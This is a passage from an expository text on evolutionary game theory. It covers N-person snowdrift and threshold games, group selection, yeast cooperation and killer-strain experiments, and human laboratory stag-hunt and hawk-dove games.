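The barrier and the mixture appear together once the population exceeds 25. When F exceeds n, the sequence is different. In one of Pacheco and colleagues' examples, with n = 10, M = 5 and F = 12, defectors always earn more in a population of 10. A population of 20 has both a barrier and a mixture, but a population of 40 has only the barrier, as an infinite population would.

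Even where the mixture exists, it may not last. Adding up the payoff differences in the boat example gives a landscape that rises by 0.2βN to the barrier, falls by only 0.015βN to the mixture, and rises by the same amount towards all-rowing. Under pairwise comparison with β = 1, this dip multiplies the mixture's lifetime by about 4 with 100 individuals and 2.7 million with 1,000. The mixture is much more fragile than the one in the two-player snowdrift game, where the corresponding exponent is 0.25βN rather than 0.015βN.

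### Many drivers at one snowdrift

Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, assumed that the benefit stays fixed while the shovellers divide the cost. If k of n drivers shovel and at least M are necessary, the payoffs are

| | At least M shovel | Fewer than M shovel |
|---|---|---|
| Shoveller | benefit − cost/k | −cost/M |
| Idler | benefit | 0 |

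With M = 1, one shoveller can clear the road alone, and the population has a stable mixture, as in the two-player game. With M above 1 and below n, the population can also have a barrier. The equilibria below use the running example's benefit of 3 and cost of 2.

| Drivers | Shovellers needed | Barrier | Stable share of shovellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | None | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | None | 30% |
| 10 | 1 | None | 8% |
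| 3 | 2 | 21% | 85% |
| 2 | 2 | 33% | 100% |

When one shoveller is enough, each driver is less willing to shovel in a larger group. The probability that nobody shovels rises from 25% with two drivers to 43% with ten. If a group of three needs two shovellers instead of one, the stable share of shovellers rises from 30% to 85%, but shovelling can no longer spread from a few individuals. When there are only two drivers and both must shovel, the game is a stag hunt.

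De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, found that when the cost of contributing is high, low and high thresholds support more cooperation than intermediate ones. If the cost is fixed and the threshold is M contributors, a player gains from contributing only when exactly M − 1 others contribute. In groups of ten with M = 5, the probability of this is at most 26%, so contributing brings no average gain if its cost exceeds 26% of the benefit. With M = 1 or M = 10, the probability can approach 100%.

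Small populations lose these equilibria for the same reason as in the stag hunt. Souza and colleagues considered a population of 50 with M = 5 and a benefit five times the cost. As groups grew larger, the range in which cooperators earned more than defectors narrowed, and it vanished when groups were nearly as large as the population. Their example is an Amish community building a church. Because the whole community takes part and benefits, defectors do better in the model, and they suggest this is why such communities often enforce participation.

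### Snowdrift games in separate groups

A population can also consist of many groups whose members never meet outsiders. McLoone and colleagues simulated 25 such groups, with two Moran processes running at once. Within each group, individuals reproduced according to their payoffs from the two-player snowdrift game. Less often, a whole group, chosen with a probability proportional to its members' average payoff, produced a copy of itself that replaced another group. There was no mutation or migration.

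Selection between groups favours cooperation because the average payoff rises with the share of cooperators. With benefit 3 and cost 2, members earn on average 2 in an all-cooperator group, 1.5 in an evenly mixed group and 0 in an all-defector group. However, group selection requires differences between groups, and selection within large groups keeps them all near the same mixture.

Those differences arise by chance when groups are small. McLoone and colleagues started all groups with 10% cooperators and tried costs of 25%, 67% and 90% of the benefit. With ten members per group, the average share of cooperators rose above the infinite-population equilibrium at all three costs. Some groups lost their defectors by chance, and copies of these groups then displaced others. With 1,000 members per group, the shares stayed close to the equilibrium throughout the 100 simulated generations.

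Once every group is uniform, all-defector groups have zero fitness and cannot reproduce, so a single all-cooperator group is enough for cooperation to take over the whole population. This result depends on the groups being completely isolated, because a defector who migrated into an all-cooperator group would earn more than the residents and could start a new mixture.

Large groups could still differ if the game varied between groups. When McLoone and colleagues gave each group a different cost, cooperation rose above the predicted average even with 1,000 members per group. Groups with lower costs had more cooperators and higher payoffs, so their version of the game spread along with their members.

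McLoone and colleagues also derived which strategy eventually takes over within a single large group. Using the diffusion approximation, they found that cooperators win if the cost is below 79.6% of the benefit, and defectors win if it is higher. But this approximation can be inaccurate when the population has to move far against selection. Antal and Scheuring's criterion, which keeps the individual steps, puts the threshold at about 81.7%. For costs between the two values, the diffusion approximation wrongly predicts that defectors win.

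## Experiments with microbes and people

Experiments could test four predictions of the models: which strategy gains when rare, where the threshold lies in a coordination game, where the mixture settles in a coexistence game, and how chance eventually ends that mixture. Experiments with yeast and human volunteers support the first three under some conditions, but none of the experiments described here tests the fourth.

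### Sugar that yeast cells share

Baker's yeast prefers simple sugars such as glucose, but it can also live on sucrose if it produces invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, this reaction takes place near the cell wall, and the producing cell captures only about 1% of the simple sugars. The rest diffuse to nearby cells. Producing invertase takes energy, so cells that produce it are cooperators and cells that don't are defectors.

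In 2009, Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden grew a strain that made invertase in competition with one that could not. In most conditions, the two strains approached a stable mixture. According to Gore's talk abstract *Games microbes play*, this happened because whichever strain was rare outperformed the common one. This advantage of being rare defines the snowdrift game, and the experiment tests both whether selection favors rare types and whether the mixture is stable.

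The coexistence depends on how growth responds to sugar. Let f be the share of producers, ε the fraction of sugar that a producer keeps, and c the cost of the enzyme. A simple payoff form is

producer: [ε + (1 − ε)f]^α − c,

non-producer: [(1 − ε)f]^α.

If α is below 1, each additional unit of sugar increases growth by less than the last. The 1% that a producer keeps therefore helps it a great deal when it is rare among starving cells, but hardly at all when it is surrounded by other producers. Gore and colleagues likewise attributed the coexistence to nonlinear benefits.

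### The same trait as a coordination game

Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia (2026), in *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection*, cite the 2009 experiment as showing that invertase production benefits the producers only when they exceed a critical frequency, which would make it a coordination game with two stable outcomes. The experiment does not support this, because producers increased in number when they were rare.

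A threshold is possible in principle if growth responds differently to sugar. In the table, ε = 0.01 and c = 0.012, and growth before costs is scaled to equal 1 when every cell produces.

| α | Producers' lead when rare | Producers' lead when nearly universal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.489 | −0.0105 | Stable mixture with 8% producers |
| 1 | −0.002 | −0.002 | Non-producers take over |
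| 2 | −0.0119 | 0.0079 | Threshold at 60% producers |

If α were 2, a little sugar would be almost useless and each addition would help more than the last, so producers would need other producers. Yeast would then play a coordination game, but the coexistence in the 2009 experiment suggests diminishing returns.

Even with diminishing returns, the game isn't always a snowdrift game. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* lists three outcomes for this system, depending on the enzyme's cost and the share of sugar that producers keep. Non-producers can take over, as in the prisoner's dilemma, producers can take over, or both can persist. The paper doesn't list a coordination game among these outcomes. With α = 0.15 and ε = 0.01 in the payoffs above, the two strains coexist if c is between about 0.0015 and 0.50.

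The confusion may come from a density threshold. A sparse culture loses most of its sugar to the surrounding liquid, so it may need a minimum number of producers to survive. That threshold determines whether the whole culture survives, not which strain gains on the other. Technology Networks' *Cheaters Lessen Colony Survival Under Stress in Yeast Experiment* reports related work by Alvaro Sanchez and Gore, in which the mixture followed a spiral path to equilibrium and mixed cultures withstood a sudden shock less well than producer-only cultures. Models with a constant population size cannot represent either effect.

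Gore also reports that spatial structure always helped producers in the yeast experiments, contrary to Hauert and Doebeli's lattice model. This is evidence against using their update rule to describe yeast, but not against spatial models in general, because some of them favour cooperators.

### Killer yeast and the critical patch

Giometto, Nelson and Murray (2021), in *Antagonism between killer yeast strains as an experimental model*, built a coordination game by genetic engineering. Each of their two strains, K1 and K2, released a toxin that killed the other strain but not its own. The researchers controlled the toxins separately, with galactose for K1 and copper for K2. If f is the share of K1, their model is

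df/dt = f(1 − f)[r₁f − r₂(1 − f)],

where r₁ and r₂ measure the strength of the two toxins. This is the replicator equation for a game with R = P = 0, S = −r₂ and T = −r₁. It has an unstable equilibrium at r₂/(r₁ + r₂). When the toxins are equally strong, the equation has the same form as that of the running stag hunt. Neither uniform population is better off than the other, however, so the experiment has the stag hunt's threshold but not its conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance.

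Giometto and colleagues define the stronger strain as the one that survives when both start with equal shares. In this game, that strain is also risk-dominant. A strain with a toxin three times as strong as its rival's still needs a starting share above one quarter to survive.

Researchers measured r₁ and r₂ by growing each killer strain with harmless cells sensitive to its toxin, then used these values to predict the outcomes of contests between the two killers. The predicted thresholds matched the observed ones at every toxin level tested. In control experiments, two harmless strains kept constant shares, so the toxins caused the threshold.

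At one galactose concentration, the threshold was close to one half. Cultures that started near it and received the same treatment moved in different directions over the next 24 hours. This resembles the even odds that the finite models predict at the threshold, but random births and deaths may not be the whole explanation. Each half-millilitre culture probably began with about 20,000 cells, assuming the overnight cultures had a typical density. In a stag hunt of that size with β = 1, chance matters only within about half a percentage point of the threshold. Small differences between wells could have an effect of similar size.

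On a surface, the invader had to start with a large enough patch to survive. Giometto and colleagues covered agar plates with a weaker version of K2 and added droplets of K1. Every 48 hours they used cloth to transfer the pattern of cells to fresh plates, 13 times in all. Every K1 patch that began below 12 square millimetres (a disc about 4 millimetres across) disappeared. All but one of the larger patches persisted and eventually expanded.

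Patch size matters because cells at the edge of a small disc have more neighbors of the other type than of their own. As the disc grows, its edge becomes straighter and the two counts become more equal. On Ellison's ring, by contrast, two adjacent players were enough for a strategy to spread.

The successful patches shrank before they grew. A strip without living cells, about 0.4 millimetres wide, formed between the strains, and both retreated from it. Giometto and colleagues could reproduce the strip only after adding nutrients to their model, because cells on both sides consumed the glucose that diffused out from under it. In the extended model, the critical area was between 8 and 14 square millimetres.

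Mutations also changed some results during the roughly four-week experiment. The exceptional patch, which kept shrinking, contained K1 cells with a weaker toxin. In another patch, K2 cells that had become resistant to K1's toxin invaded again. A game with fixed payoffs therefore described the early contest well, but not always its end.

### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck published a laboratory comparison of three stag hunts in 2001. Groups of eight people played for 75 rounds with changing partners.

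| Incentive to choose well | Stag with stag | Stag with hare | Hare with stag | Hare with hare | Stag's lead at share x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 50x − 40 |
| Medium | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 25x − 20 |
| Weak | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 15x − 12 |

The threshold is 80% stag hunters in all three games, so hare hunting is risk-dominant. In a group of eight, hunting stag is the better choice only if at least six of the other seven also hunt stag. The games differ in the optimisation premium, the amount a player gains by choosing the better strategy. Under pairwise comparison, multiplying every payoff difference by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the selection intensity β by that constant, so the three games are equivalent to one game played at three selection intensities.

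More than half of the players began by hunting stag, but too few to reach the threshold. Hare hunting then spread, especially where the premium was largest. This fits the model, in which stronger selection makes a population that starts below the threshold less likely to cross it by chance.

The games also differed in how safe it was to hunt hare. A hare hunter's payoff varied by only 5 points in the first game, which had the largest premium, but by 20 in the second and 30 in the third. A stag hunter's payoff ranged from 0 to 45 in all three.

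*Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* describes an experiment that separated the two influences by comparing three stag hunts. It used a riskiness ratio, which relates the payoff ranges of the two strategies. Lowering this ratio at a constant premium sharply increased hare hunting, but raising the premium at a constant ratio did not change how often players chose each strategy.

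This is evidence against models in which only the difference between average payoffs matters. Two games with the same threshold and premium have the same payoff difference at every share of stag hunters, so pairwise comparison predicts the same behaviour in both. Mohammadi and colleagues' risk-averse players would behave differently in the two games, as the volunteers did.

People sometimes settle on hunting stag. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had people play a series of similar but not identical stag hunts. When a convention emerged, it was the payoff-dominant one, as in an earlier experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio. Players seem to have carried a general principle, such as choosing the option that is best for everyone, from one game to the next. The models can't represent such a principle because their only strategies are "stag" and "hare", yet it can affect which convention people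 reach.

### Hawks and doves in two minutes

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested the stable mixture with a continuous-time hawk-dove game. They ran eight sessions, seven with 12 participants and one with 10. Each session had 20 periods of 120 seconds, during which players earned money continuously and could change strategy at any time.

With doves as cooperators, two doves earned 9 each (R) and two hawks earned 0 each (P). When a hawk met a dove, the hawk earned 15 (T) and the dove 3 (S). The interior equilibrium for these payoffs is one third doves and two thirds hawks.

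In half of the periods, everyone played against everyone else. The computer assigned each player a random starting strategy, so about half began as hawks. The average share of hawks reached two thirds within seconds and stayed close to that level. Earnings fell to about 55% of what players would have earned if everyone had played dove, almost exactly as predicted.

In the other periods, the computer divided the participants into two populations and matched each person only with members of the other. The game then has two stable outcomes, in which one population plays hawk and the other plays dove. The mixed equilibrium becomes unstable, because a slight excess of hawks in one population makes dove the better choice in the other, which encourages more hawks in the first.

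Nobody told the players which arrangement was in use, and the screen gave no obvious clue. Yet by the end of a two-population period, the more hawkish group had at least three more hawks than the other, out of about six players in each. In the one-population periods, the same groups differed by about one. The separation was still incomplete after two minutes, but it was striking because players in the dovish group were moving toward a payoff of 3 and their opponents toward 15.

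The two-population periods also tested the prediction that the outcome is certain if one population starts with more than two thirds hawks and the other with fewer. When the random start favoured the group that had been hawkish in the previous period, that group became hawkish again about 90% of the time. When it favoured the other group, each outcome was about equally likely. The outcome therefore depended on the starting point and also on the players' experience, which the replicator equation ignores. Hawk play also rose sharply at the start of these periods, even late in the session. Oprea and colleagues suggest that players were briefly fighting over which group would give way.

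According to Oprea and colleagues, Friedman found more behaviour at odds with evolutionary game theory in experiments from 1996 when a population had fewer than six players. In his one-population hawk-dove games, the population came within two players of the mixed equilibrium in almost seven eighths of cases, but within one player in fewer than a third. Chance alone could produce much of this scatter. In the running snowdrift game with 12 players and β = 1, for example, the number of cooperators has a standard deviation of 2.4 while the mixture lasts.

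### How people revise their choices

Under the Fermi rule, people choose almost at random when two strategies earn nearly the same, and choose the better one more often as the difference grows. Oprea and colleagues found this general pattern. In the one-population periods, hawks and doves soon earned almost equal amounts, and only about 60% of players were using the better strategy at any moment. In the two-population periods, the incentive was larger and the share was about 80%.

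Any rule with payoff-dependent errors would produce the same pattern, whether players copy others or choose their own best reply. But in a group of 12, copying and best reply lead to different equilibria. With eight hawks and four doves, a hawk earns 5.5 and a dove 4.6, so a dove who imitates would become a hawk. However, that dove would then earn only 4.1, because it would face eight other hawks, while each current hawk faces seven. Best reply therefore keeps the group at eight hawks, while imitation reaches equilibrium at nine.

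The observed average of about two thirds corresponds to eight, which favours best replies, although frequent random switching could also lower a group of imitators' average from nine. Players saw only the average payoff of their opponents, so they could not choose an individual role model, as the Fermi rule assumes they do. Most players also specialised in one strategy instead of alternating between the two, which matches models where a mixture consists of two pure types.

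*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) measured imitation more directly. People on a virtual lattice interacted with their immediate neighbours, and the experiment recorded when they adopted a neighbour's strategy. Spontaneous changes of strategy, which correspond to mutations, were more frequent than many models assume.

The two-state formula for the stag hunt holds only if such changes are rare. It gives the share of time a population spends in each of two nearly uniform states, and a group of people who often experiment may never settle into either one.

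*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compared several update rules with experimental results. It described each player by two probabilities of cooperating, one after having cooperated and one after having defected, which could depend on what the neighbours had done. Only reinforcement learning, in which players repeat actions that earned them high payoffs, reproduced all the experimental outcomes. Adding random mutations to the models did not change this conclusion.

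The comparison used the prisoner's dilemma, so it does not show that people learn the same way in a stag hunt or a snowdrift game. Still, it weakens the case for treating the Fermi rule as a literal description of human behaviour. The rule is roughly right about the effect of payoffs, but not about where people get their information or how often they experiment. These details have little effect on the predicted direction of change, but a large effect on fixation probabilities and times.

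### Why nobody has watched a mixture end by chance

Microbes and people are unsuitable for this test for opposite reasons. A yeast strain that has disappeared from a culture cannot return without contamination or mutation, so fixation is a real event. But yeast cultures are very large compared with the populations in the models. In the running example of the snowdrift game, with 20,000 individuals, the mixture is predicted to last more than 10²³ generations even under weak selection (β = 0.01). An experiment of a few weeks can show that a mixture is stable, but not whether it would last for ever or only for a very long time. Over a longer period, mutations would probably change the game first, as they did on some of Giometto and colleagues' plates.

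Groups of people are small enough to lose a strategy during an experiment. In the running snowdrift example at β = 1, an even mixture of 12 players would last only 48 generations on average. If each player reconsidered every two seconds, that would be about a minute and a half, less than one period in Oprea and colleagues' experiment. However, a person can choose dove when nobody else is playing it, so a lost strategy can return and the group has no final state.

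An experimenter could make the loss of a strategy permanent by allowing players to adopt only strategies that someone else is currently using. The mixture would then end when the last dove switched. Repeating the experiment with many groups of different sizes would show whether the mixture's average lifetime grows exponentially with group size, although the result would apply only to people under an imposed imitation rule.

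Keeping a microbial population small is harder. An experimenter could transfer only 20 cells to each fresh culture, but these would need about ten doublings to reach 20,000, and selection would favour the mixture throughout that growth. Chance at each transfer would have to overcome this selection, so the mixture's lifetime could differ greatly from its lifetime in a population that always has 20 members.
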